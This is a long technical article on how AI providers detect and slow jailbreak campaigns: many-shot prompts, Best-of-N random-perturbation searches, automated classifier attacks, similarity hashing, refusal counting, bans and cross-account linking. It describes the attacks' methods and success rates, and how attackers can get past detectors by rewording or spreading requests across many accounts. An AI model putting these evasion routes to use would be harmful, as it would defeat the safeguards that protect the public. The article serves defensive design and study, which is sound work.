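Suppose a service receives 20,000 very long prompts in a day, of which 20 are many-shot jailbreaks. If it flagged every long prompt, only 1 alarm in 1,000 would be correct. A format check that kept every attack and 5% of the legitimate prompts would leave 20 attacks among about 1,000 false alarms. If a classifier for the final question then kept 18 of those attacks and 1% of the false alarms, about 64% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The classifier accounts for most of the improvement, but it only has to examine the roughly 1,000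 prompts that pass the format check.

Length can also cause false alarms when a classifier fails to give a readable verdict. On average, the classifiers that Chen, Wu and Hu tested were about as accurate on long harmless texts as on short ones. But at the greatest length, four of them gave unreadable verdicts in 6.5% to 40% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. For WildGuard, one of the four, the error rate on harmless texts rose from 16% to 43%. A provider that blocks a request whenever its classifier fails to give a clear verdict would block many of its customers' longest documents.

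### Changing the prompt

A provider can also alter a suspicious prompt before the model reads it. In the best-known result, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The researchers put a warning before and after a prompt with 205 examples, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. Anthropic introduces the result as an example of "classification and modification of the prompt", but the paper's appendix shows that no classifier chose which prompts to change. The result therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier would find suspicious prompts.

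Another defence in the same study put 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt and reduced attack success only to 54%. The position of the added text may explain much of the difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one harmful question with a refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success was 63.5% without this example, 58% with it at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% after the attacker's question.

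A warning or an example does not block anyone, so a provider can add it to every long prompt and tolerate many false alarms. Anil and colleagues left the effect on ordinary use for later work. In tests by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the added example lowered GPT-4o's scores on two long-document benchmarks by 0.2 and 0.3 points. Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts in one test, up from 9.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate doubled in another but stayed low, rising from 1.6% to 3.2%.

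Anthropic considered limiting the context window, which it called the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it did not want to deprive other users of long inputs.

### How well the attack works on newer models

Many-shot jailbreaking still works well on small open models without extra defences. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of up to 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B using HarmBench. The rate was about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 examples, it was 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3.

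Models that reason before they respond may be more resistant. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested many-shot attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of misuse prompts, but up to 25% on a reworded version. On arithmetic problems, where the attacker tried to force a wrong answer, the success rate fell towards zero as the models spent longer reasoning. More reasoning did not clearly help with the reworded misuse prompts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguity about which responses break the rules.

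The large commercial models resist many-shot jailbreaking much better than Claude 2.0 did, even though Anil and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable. Safety training has probably improved, but outside testers cannot easily tell whether the model itself or the provider's filters stopped an attack, so Kim and colleagues left out most commercial models.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks of any kind in models released in 2026. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A method that works 10% of the time would not count as universal, but an attacker with 100 harmful questions could still use it to get about ten answers with only 100 requests.

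## Jailbreak attempts that repeat near-identical prompts

Unlike a many-shot jailbreak, an iterative jailbreak search sends its attempts as separate requests, so a provider can look for the similarity between them.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The simplest version is Best-of-N jailbreaking, where *N* is the number of tries. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using 159 harmful tasks from HarmBench. For each task, their program randomly changed the capitalisation, scrambled some letters and altered some characters, while keeping the text readable. It sent the result to a model, and GPT-4o graded the response. If the response was harmless, the program made new random changes to the original and tried again, up to 10,000 times. The researchers manually checked every response that GPT-4o marked as harmful.

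With 10,000 tries, the attack succeeded on 89% of the tasks against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro with its optional safety filter turned off. A single try with the unaltered text worked on 0.6% of the tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none against Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 100 tries, the attack had already succeeded on 41% of the tasks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

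Across 500 tries, randomly altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many tasks as unaltered ones, depending on the model. But no particular change was responsible. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time, and the researchers found no clear link between the changes and the content of the task. A blocklist of successful prompts would therefore achieve little, and the long series of failures before a success is easier to recognise.

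These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are history, but the method is still among Anthropic's reasons for retaining prompts.

### Why repetition pays

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. All *N* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 99.3% in 500. A provider that stops the attacker after 20 tries limits that chance to 18%.

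For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, the success rate was 41% after 100 tries and still only 78% after 10,000. If every task had the same *p*, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would mean that *p* was about 0.5%, and the rate would reach 99.5% after 1,000 tries.

The main reason is that some tasks are much harder than others. In this invented example, each try has a 5% chance of success on half the tasks and a 0.01% chance on the other half.

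| Tries | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Formula with the average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.01% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

Repeated attempts succeed quickly on the easy tasks, and the overall success rate then rises slowly as they succeed on the hard ones. If 100 tries at a task have failed, it is probably a hard one, so the next try is less likely to work than the first was.

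Attempts can also depend on each other more directly. Some search programs use each response to choose the next prompt, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A provider can reduce the chance of success by moving a suspicious account to a more conservative model.

Hughes and colleagues found that the overall success rate roughly follows a power law:

−log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*)

This resembles the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, but *N* counts separate prompts instead of examples inside one prompt. Each tenfold increase in *N* divides the left side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side fell from 0.89 at 100 tries to 0.25 at 10,000, a factor of about 1.9 per tenfold increase, so *b* is about 0.28. If all tasks had the same *p*, the left side would shrink exponentially and soon be close to zero. Using results from the first 1,000 tries, the researchers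 predicted the text success rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the data and found that each task alone does follow the simple formula. The power law appears only in the average, and only if enough tasks have a very small *p*. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law because the attack succeeded on every task within the allowed number of tries, so no hard tasks remained to slow the rise in the average success rate.

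This matters to a provider that tests its own model with a small number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured each task's success rate over 100 tries on GPT-4.1-mini and put it into the simple formula. The formula predicted that the attack would succeed on 77.2% of tasks after 1,000 tries, but the actual figure was 92.6%. A task with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimated *p* of zero, so the formula predicts that the attack will never succeed on it. A statistical model that allowed for very small values of *p* predicted 89.4%.

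The power law may be only an approximation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the exponent changes as *N* grows, so extrapolating far beyond the measured range is risky.

### Could a filter for single prompts be enough?

A second model can flag scrambled text as odd without seeing any earlier prompts. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times whether a prompt was dangerous or an attempt at a jailbreak, and counted each "yes" twice as heavily as a "no". With either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the much smaller Llama 3 8B as the judge, this blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published and at least 99.8% of 1,000 new ones that had worked on Llama 3 8B.

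That is a strong result for a stateless check, but the attacker had chosen those prompts to get past one model with no filter in place. In the false-alarm test, Claude blocked none of 250 normal prompts and Llama blocked one, but 250 prompts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1%.

Repeated attempts can also get past a good filter. Suppose that an attempt has a 1% chance of success without the filter, and that the filter misses 0.2% of the attempts that would have worked. The chance per attempt falls to 0.002%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would still have an 18% chance of at least one success if the filter's errors were independent. To prevent this, the provider has to detect the repetition.

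### Three ways to compare prompts

The method that needs the least computation is an exact hash. The provider first normalises the text, for example by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. A hash function then turns the text into a short fingerprint, which is the same for identical texts. Because of the normalisation, prompts that differ only in capitalisation still match, but a single scrambled word produces a completely different fingerprint.

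Another method measures how many short sequences of characters or words two prompts share. It divides the number of sequences that appear in both prompts by the number that appear in either, a measure called Jaccard similarity:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The prompts "open the red door" and "open the rde door" each contain 15 different three-character sequences, counting spaces as characters. They share 11, such as "ope" and "doo", and have 15 + 15 − 11 = 19 different sequences between them, so the overlap is 11/19, or 0.58. If the sequences are pairs of words instead, each prompt has three and only "open the" appears in both, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. Scrambled letters reduce the overlap much less with character sequences, because one damaged word changes every word sequence that contains it.

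Comparing full sets is slow for an account with thousands of earlier prompts. MinHash, which *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) credits to a 1997 paper by Broder, replaces each set with a short signature. A hash function gives every sequence in a prompt a number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest. In the example, each of the 19 sequences is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two prompts have the same minimum only if that sequence is one of the 11 they share, so the chance of a match is 11/19, which equals the overlap. With 64 hash functions, the share of matches estimates the overlap with a standard error of about 0.06.

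The provider still needs to avoid comparing each new signature with every old one. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes removing near-duplicates from a collection of Somali web pages, divides the 64 values into 16 bands of four. It compares two texts in full only if all four values match in at least one band. Two texts with overlap *s* meet this condition with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶, which is the repeated-trial formula again. The probability is 99.98% for an overlap of 0.8, 85% for the example's 0.58 and only 2.5% for 0.2. A lookup table of bands can therefore find most close matches and skip nearly everything else.

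The last method compares meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method can match two prompts that share no words.

| Method | Work for each new prompt | What it misses | Typical false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash after normalising | One hash and one lookup | Any change to a letter | A retry of the same request |
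| Sequence overlap with MinHash | Dozens of hashes and a few lookups | Rewording and translation | Two uses of one template |
| Embedding distance | Running a model, then searching for neighbours | Some heavily garbled text | Two innocent questions on one topic |

A provider can run the methods in this order and stop when one finds a match. For Best-of-N jailbreaking, character overlap probably gives the best detection for the compute it uses, because the attack changes the spelling but not the wording. The similarity threshold has to be fairly low, because each prompt has its own random changes, so two prompts differ more from each other than from the original.

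### A detector for one account

A basic detector has three settings: a time window, a similarity threshold and a count threshold. Suppose these are one hour, an overlap of 0.5 and 20 matches. When a request arrives, the detector computes the prompt's signature and looks up the same account's signatures from the past hour. It counts those with an overlap of at least 0.5 and raises an alarm if there are 20 or more. It then stores the new signature and deletes any over an hour old.

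In effect, this is a rate limit that applies only to similar prompts. An account can send about 20 variants of one prompt per hour without triggering an alarm, so 10,000 tries would take about three weeks. The same account can send thousands of unrelated prompts in that time.

Each setting involves a compromise. A longer window catches slower searches but needs more storage. If each signature has 64 values of eight bytes, an account sending the 4,000 requests per minute allowed in Anthropic's Start tier would generate about 3 gigabytes of signatures per day. A lower similarity threshold catches prompts that have been altered more heavily, but also flags more innocent ones. A lower count threshold gives the attacker fewer tries, which matters because some searches are short. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 tries to reach one success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their method alone,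 but 274 when they combined it with a many-shot prompt.

### From images to text

The design comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it, such as a photograph of a dog that the classifier labels as a truck. An attacker who can only send images and see the labels may need to try thousands of slightly different versions of an image to find an adversarial example.

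In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed looking for that series instead of judging each image on its own. Their detector converted each image into 256 numbers and stored them in the account's history. It then measured the average distance from a new image to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. If that distance fell below a threshold, the provider would cancel the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

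The detector was tested against two existing attacks. One needed an average of 14,720 queries to succeed and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one detection for every 51 queries. The detector needed 50 earlier images for its comparison, so it caught the attacks almost as soon as it could. An attacker would have had to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

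*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison faster. The system hashes overlapping segments of each image and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. It rejects an image if its fingerprint shares enough hashes with any earlier one. It detected most of the attacks after two to six queries, and none succeeded when the attacker continued after the first detection. Programmers had already used such fingerprints on text to find plagiarised code and spam, but Li and colleagues left protecting language models to future work.

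This was possible with images because an adversarial image has to stay close to the original to serve its purpose, so the attacker cannot avoid sending similar images. Ordinary users rarely send near-identical ones. In the attacks that Li and colleagues examined, consecutive images were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, note that designers usually choose similarity thresholds by hand, and that every choice involves a trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. Attackers have also adapted to these detectors, though *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues that one such attack succeeds only by adding so much noise that the resulting image is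 useless.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the method does not transfer easily to text. An attacker can reword a question completely and still want the same answer, so there is no limit on how much a prompt can differ from the original. Ordinary users of language models also routinely send similar prompts.

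Their tests still show that similarity is useful. The detector they used groups prompts from all users by embedding, and a language model judges each group that reaches five prompts. Two search programs that beat a stateless classifier on 77% and 80% of tasks succeeded on 0% and 9% against this detector, which also stopped Best-of-N. Those runs contained no ordinary traffic, which probably made the attacks easier to group. Attackers who knew the detector's general design and adapted to it succeeded on up to 100% of the tasks, so a provider cannot rely on similarity alone.

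### Legitimate work that repeats itself

Templates are the most common source of innocent matches. A retailer might send the same instructions 10,000 times with a different product name each time. If the instructions produce 2,000 distinct sequences and each product adds 20 of its own, any two prompts overlap by 2,000/2,040, or 98%. Two unrelated questions to an app that puts the same long instructions before each one would also score 98%. A provider can reduce these matches by removing the opening that an account's prompts share and comparing only the rest.

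Batch labelling also repeats the same instructions, with a new item to classify in each prompt. After the detector removes the instructions, the items usually have little in common. Content moderation is harder to distinguish from a jailbreak campaign, because thousands of the items may be harmful and some will be copies of the same abusive message.

Software developers also repeat prompts in regression testing, to check that a change has not broken their app. These prompts tend to be exact copies that arrive in batches after each update. Automatic retries are exact copies too, but they follow an error or a timeout. An exact hash identifies both, and the detector can leave out requests that never received a response, since an attacker learns little from them.

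An AI agent that resends its whole history at every step sends prompts that each overlap heavily with the last. These prompts get longer because each one begins with the previous prompt and adds text at the end, whereas the variants in a Best-of-N search are all about the same length.

The differences between prompts often reveal more than the amount of overlap. In legitimate work they usually carry information, such as a new name, record or test result, while in a Best-of-N search they carry none. Few customers have a reason to send the same sentence with 40 random patterns of capital letters, so a detector could look for prompts that differ before normalising and match afterwards. This check would miss an attacker who rewords the prompts.

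Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000,000 accounts are running jailbreak searches and that 2% of the rest run repetitive jobs. A detector based only on similarity would flag about 20,000 honest accounts along with the 100 abusive ones, a precision of 0.5%. Rejection, the penalty that Li and colleagues chose, would also do more harm here, because a false alarm would reject a customer's entire templated job rather than one photograph. It is therefore better to respond to a similarity alarm by examining the group of prompts, or checking how often the model refused them, than by blocking the account.

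Developers who test their own apps against published jailbreaks are the hardest to tell apart from attackers, because they may run the same search program on the same harmful tasks. To distinguish them, the provider would have to know who the customer is and what testing it has agreed to let them do.

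## Slowing an account when its refusals rise

An automated jailbreak search can defeat a strong classifier and still have conspicuously many of its requests flagged. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, describes one such search of its own in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026. The search took about 660,000 requests and $330 to defeat Constitutional Classifiers, the system that guards Anthropic's models against dangerous requests, and about 800,000 requests and $210 to defeat the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. Human testers had earlier spent some 3,700 hours on a version of Anthropic's system and found only one jailbreak that worked on every test question. The automated search cost roughly a twentieth of a cent per request or less, which would deter almost nobody.

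The flags are a much bigger obstacle. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, say that the search triggers many flags, which would get the attacker banned on many systems. They tested GPT-5 with accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. They doubt that better classifiers for single exchanges can fully prevent the attack, and advise providers to add "batch-level monitoring", which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed defences against the attack.

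If a classifier flagged half of the 660,000 requests and the provider banned each account at its hundredth flag, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts, compared with one if there were no bans. The provider also has a reason to act early, because the finished jailbreak works on questions that were not used in the search, so the people who use it later may trigger few flags.

### Counting refusals

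A refusal monitor counts each account's refusals and flags over a period, compares the total with what similar accounts receive, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The provider then decides how to respond.

The count should include classifier blocks as well as model refusals. Davies and colleagues attacked only the classifiers and used a simple existing jailbreak to get past the models' refusals, so a monitor that counted only refusals would have missed most of the evidence.

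A provider can log its classifiers' decisions directly, but it has to interpret a model's refusals because they are ordinary text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracked refusals over time, gives examples of both. GPT-5 and DeepSeek returned error messages for blocked prompts, while GPT-4.1 sometimes declined in its own words because a passage was too long, which is not evidence of abuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, uses a jury of models to find "soft" refusals, which are responses that do not really answer the question.

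The next step is to calculate the expected number of refusals, λ = *np*, where *n* is the number of requests the account sends and *p* is the share of requests from similar accounts that the model refuses. It is also useful to compare the account with its own history, because a sudden rise in refusals may mean that somebody has stolen its credentials.

Suppose that an account sends 200 requests in a day and similar accounts have a refusal rate of 1%, so λ = 2. If refusals are rare and independent of each other, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution:

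*P*(*k* refusals) = e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

Adding the probabilities for 13, 14, 15 and so on gives about a 2 in 10 million chance of 13 or more refusals. A provider that tested 100,000 such accounts every day would expect one false alarm every seven weeks. An attacker whose requests were refused half the time would reach the threshold after about 26 requests.

### When refusals come in bursts

Real refusals are not independent. A user whose request is refused usually rephrases it and tries again. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends doing so with a narrower scope if the request is allowed. A program may resend a blocked request automatically, and an agent working on one sensitive task can be refused at every step.

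In a simple model of this, every incident produces a burst of four refusals, and an account averages half an incident per day. The expected number of refusals is still 2 a day, but four incidents are now enough to reach 13. The table shows how often an honest account would trigger an alarm at different thresholds.

| Refusals that trigger an alarm | Independent refusals | Bursts of four |
|---|---|---|
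| 5 or more | 1 in 19 | 1 in 11 |
| 9 or more | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 70 |
| 13 or more | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 570 |
| 29 or more | Practically never | 1 in 16 million |

With a threshold of 13, the provider that expected one false alarm in seven weeks under the Poisson model would get about 175 per day. It would have to raise the threshold to 29 to make false alarms as rare as it expected. The higher threshold makes little difference when detecting a large search, since an attacker with half of all requests refused would reach it after about 58 requests.

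Counting each burst as one incident would also reduce false alarms, but it would hide an iterative jailbreak search, which is one very long burst. A monitor can avoid this by also recording the length of the longest burst, since people tend to give up after a few attempts while a program may continue for thousands.

A provider can set the threshold without knowing the right distribution, by looking at last month's records for similar accounts and choosing a value that very few of those accounts exceeded. The records will include some undetected attackers, which raises the threshold a little.

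The refusal count can also reduce false positives from the similarity detector in the previous section, which flagged 20,000 honest accounts along with 100 abusive ones. Suppose that a threshold of 13 refusals leaves 90 of the abusive accounts and 1 in 570 of the honest ones flagged. About 35 honest accounts remain, and precision rises from 0.5% to 72%. This calculation assumes that customers with repetitive jobs get no more refusals than other customers, which is wrong for a content moderation firm.

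### Choosing a response

| Response | Effect on an automated search | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Growing delays | Each further refusal takes longer to obtain | Seconds or minutes of waiting |
| Lower limit | Fewer attempts per hour | Large jobs slow down or fail |
| Stricter classifiers | Each attempt is less likely to succeed | More harmless requests refused |
| Human review | None until the reviewer acts | Loss of privacy |
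| Suspension | Stops on that account | Loss of the service |

Delays are the mildest response. Suppose a provider makes an account wait one second after its first refusal and doubles the wait after each further refusal, up to one minute. An honest user would wait three seconds in total after two refusals and about eight minutes after 13. An attacker who incurred 330,000 refusals on one account would wait about 229 days. If the refusals were split evenly among 100 accounts, each account would wait a little over two days. The delay works only if it applies to all of an account's requests, because otherwise the attacker could send other requests during the wait.

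Slowing an account in this way resembles the exponential backoff described earlier, but in exponential backoff the client waits in response to load and can return to full speed once a request succeeds. Here the provider imposes the wait because it suspects abuse, even when it has spare capacity. The provider should reduce the delay gradually, since an attacker could otherwise easily regain full speed by mixing in a few harmless requests.

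Lowering an account's request limit slows it only if the new limit is below the rate at which it sends requests. Halving an allowance of 4,000 requests per minute does not slow somebody who sends 50. A more precise method is to give each account a second token bucket that loses a credit only when a request is refused. If the bucket held 20 credits and gained one per hour, most honest customers would never notice it, but 330,000 refusals would take almost 38 years.

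Stricter classifiers can make an account's refusal rate misleading as evidence of abuse. OpenAI applies a more conservative setting to higher-risk accounts, which blocks most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that GPT-6 Astra normally allows. An honest security researcher moved to that setting will get more refusals for the same work. If the monitor still compares the account with those on the standard setting, the extra refusals will look like further evidence of abuse and may lead to suspension. The monitor should instead compare the account with others on the stricter setting.

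Human review can prevent such mistakes, but it is slow and requires someone to read a customer's prompts. It makes the most sense before a suspension, because a mistaken suspension does the most harm.

### Warnings, bans and appeals

OpenAI's published enforcement policy for GPT-6 Astra includes most of these steps. Accounts that reach set thresholds for biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk may undergo a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a trusted access programme, restrict the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The signals it considers include repeated attempts to get forbidden help. OpenAI says the thresholds differ between products and change over time.

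Penalties also differ in how easily a customer can reverse them. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a seven-day loss of access, and customers who need access back sooner can appeal to customer support. Human review and warnings come before an individual end user is suspended. But OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an end-user identifier that it has blocked under its biology or chemistry rules.

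Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds, so the violations behind a developer's warning may come from many different users. Its usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allows it to "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access. Banned users can appeal, and members of a paused organisation can request a review.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the same months of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans. Bans rose more than sixteenfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

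These figures do not show how accurate a refusal monitor is. The bans cover many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and the company listed more of its policies for the 2026 total than for the earlier one. The share of successful appeals is not a false-positive rate either, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026. Some of the rest were probably innocent people who opened another account or went to a competitor.

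### How much time a ban costs an attacker

A ban matters to an attacker mainly because it takes time to get another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how to include that time in an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns a hypothetical company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and warns and then bans those who continue.

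The company hires a red team to attack its safeguards and measures how long the testers take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Real bans would keep interrupting this work and make the results erratic, so the company tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts despite the company's identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

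The estimate of risk rests on this equation:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the model has answered, and *Q* is how many an attacker would make per day without safeguards. *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards, including time lost to bans. The functions *p*_pre and *p*_post give the attacker's chance of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. Under the equation, an attacker with the same answers has the same chance of success with safeguards as without, but reaches that point later.

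Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 requests and makes 10 per day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. Getting past the classifiers adds another 30 days. The attacker is also banned 15 times. If each replacement account takes two days to obtain, the bans add 30 more days, for a total of 90. If each takes five minutes, the bans add only 75 minutes. Bans therefore provide little protection without identity checks or some other obstacle to opening accounts.

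Clymer and colleagues convert the delay into a level of risk by estimating how long novices would be willing to persist. If 40% would continue for 30 days but only 5% for 90, safeguards that extend the time needed from 30 days to 90 would reduce the number who persist long enough by a factor of eight.

The $330 cost of Davies and colleagues' search does not include any such penalty for bans. Their paper shows that the search can defeat the classifier, but a realistic estimate of the attacker's effort would have to include the time and money spent replacing accounts.

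The method suits harms that need many requests over days or weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause harm, and they describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, although one person can find a jailbreak and share it with others. To address this, they separately simulate the sudden release of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, which left the company time to fix the problem within its one-month deadline.

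OpenAI uses similar reasoning for known biological threats. It worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create enough friction.

### Honest users with many refusals

Some legitimate users are refused far more often than the average customer. Under its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed only 2.4% of the tasks in an OpenAI test that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. A security company without approval that sent 200 such tasks could expect about 195 failures, probably most of them refusals, and would exceed any threshold discussed above. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool for this reason, and has expanded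 its trusted access programmes. Approved customers get fewer refusals and a suitable baseline, though OpenAI continues to monitor them.

A content moderation firm can have a high refusal rate even if it never asks for harmful help, because its prompts contain the abusive posts it wants the model to label. If classifiers normally block 10% of its prompts, the firm should expect 20 blocks in 200 requests, and 13 would be unusually low. The provider can compare the firm with other moderation firms or agree on an expected rate when it signs up. The provider should still run some checks on the firm, since an attacker could steal its credentials or pretend to be a moderator.

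The main danger for a person in distress is that a delay or suspension could cut off a conversation in which the model might have directed them to help. Someone who repeatedly asks about self-harm may receive several refusals and so trigger these penalties. A provider should keep separate counts of refusals for different subjects and reserve the penalties for subjects where they make sense. Combining information across conversations can also help such users. An OpenAI safeguard does this so that the model can recognise signs of risk that no single message reveals and try to calm the situation.

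### When the model changes

A new model can raise refusals for everybody at once. In SecureBio's tests, the safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 99% of harmless biology requests, while GPT-6 Astra allowed 95.3%. A biologist who sent 200 similar requests would have about 2 refused by the old model and more than 9 by the new one. Even if refusals were independent, the chance of 13 or more would rise from 2 in 10 million to about 16%. The new model also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, so the extra refusals of harmless requests were partly a side effect of an improvement.

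A customer who switches models can see refusals rise or fall without changing any prompts. In OpenAI's own test with harmless biology prompts, the refusal rate was 8.3% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5. Some developers noticed such a change in 2025 and complained on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5 was flagging harmless prompts (*Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*).

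The provider can correct for this by calculating a separate baseline for each version of the model and its classifiers, using traffic from the same hours. If refusals triple for almost every account after an update, the baseline triples too, and those accounts don't stand out. For the first few hours, when there is little data, the provider could turn off automatic suspensions. It should still allow delays and human review, because attackers are also likely to try a new model as soon as it appears.

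### What a visible block reveals

The attack by Davies and colleagues relied only on whether the classifier flagged each request, so every visible block helps an attacker running such a search. A provider could hide its blocks, for example by returning a deliberately weaker answer without explanation, but honest users could not then recognise a mistaken block or appeal against it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard that made the model less effective at developing competing AI models. Anthropic told users whenever a classifier for cybersecurity, biology or distillation passed their request to an older model, but not when this safeguard took effect. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, called this one of the more "eyebrow-raising" details of the release. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised its *System Card*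 (2026) for Fable 5 to note that it had updated how the safeguard behaves.

A provider can show users that it has blocked a request without revealing how close the account is to a penalty. It can also vary the time between an account reaching the threshold and being banned, so that an attacker cannot tell which request caused the ban. A longer delay, however, allows the attacker more attempts. Warnings give an honest developer time to find the user responsible, but they also alert an attacker, who can then move to another account.

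Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. Monitoring individual accounts helps only if each account sends enough requests to stand out. If an attacker spread 660,000 requests evenly over 100,000 accounts, each would send six or seven, and none could reach even the lower threshold of 13 refusals.

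## Linking related requests across accounts

When a campaign spreads 660,000 requests across accounts that each send only six or seven, a provider has to compare prompts from accounts that appear unrelated to find the connected requests. The same comparison can expose a harmful project that attackers have divided into ordinary-looking tasks. Brown and colleagues cite a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers targeted about thirty organisations and gave Claude small jobs that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

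Anthropic linked the requests after the fact. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published a monitor meant to link related requests as they arrive.

### How the live monitor works

Each request goes through up to four steps:

1. A language model scores the request for suspiciousness from 0 to 1, looking only at that conversation. This is an ordinary stateless monitor.
2. The system computes an embedding of the conversation so far.
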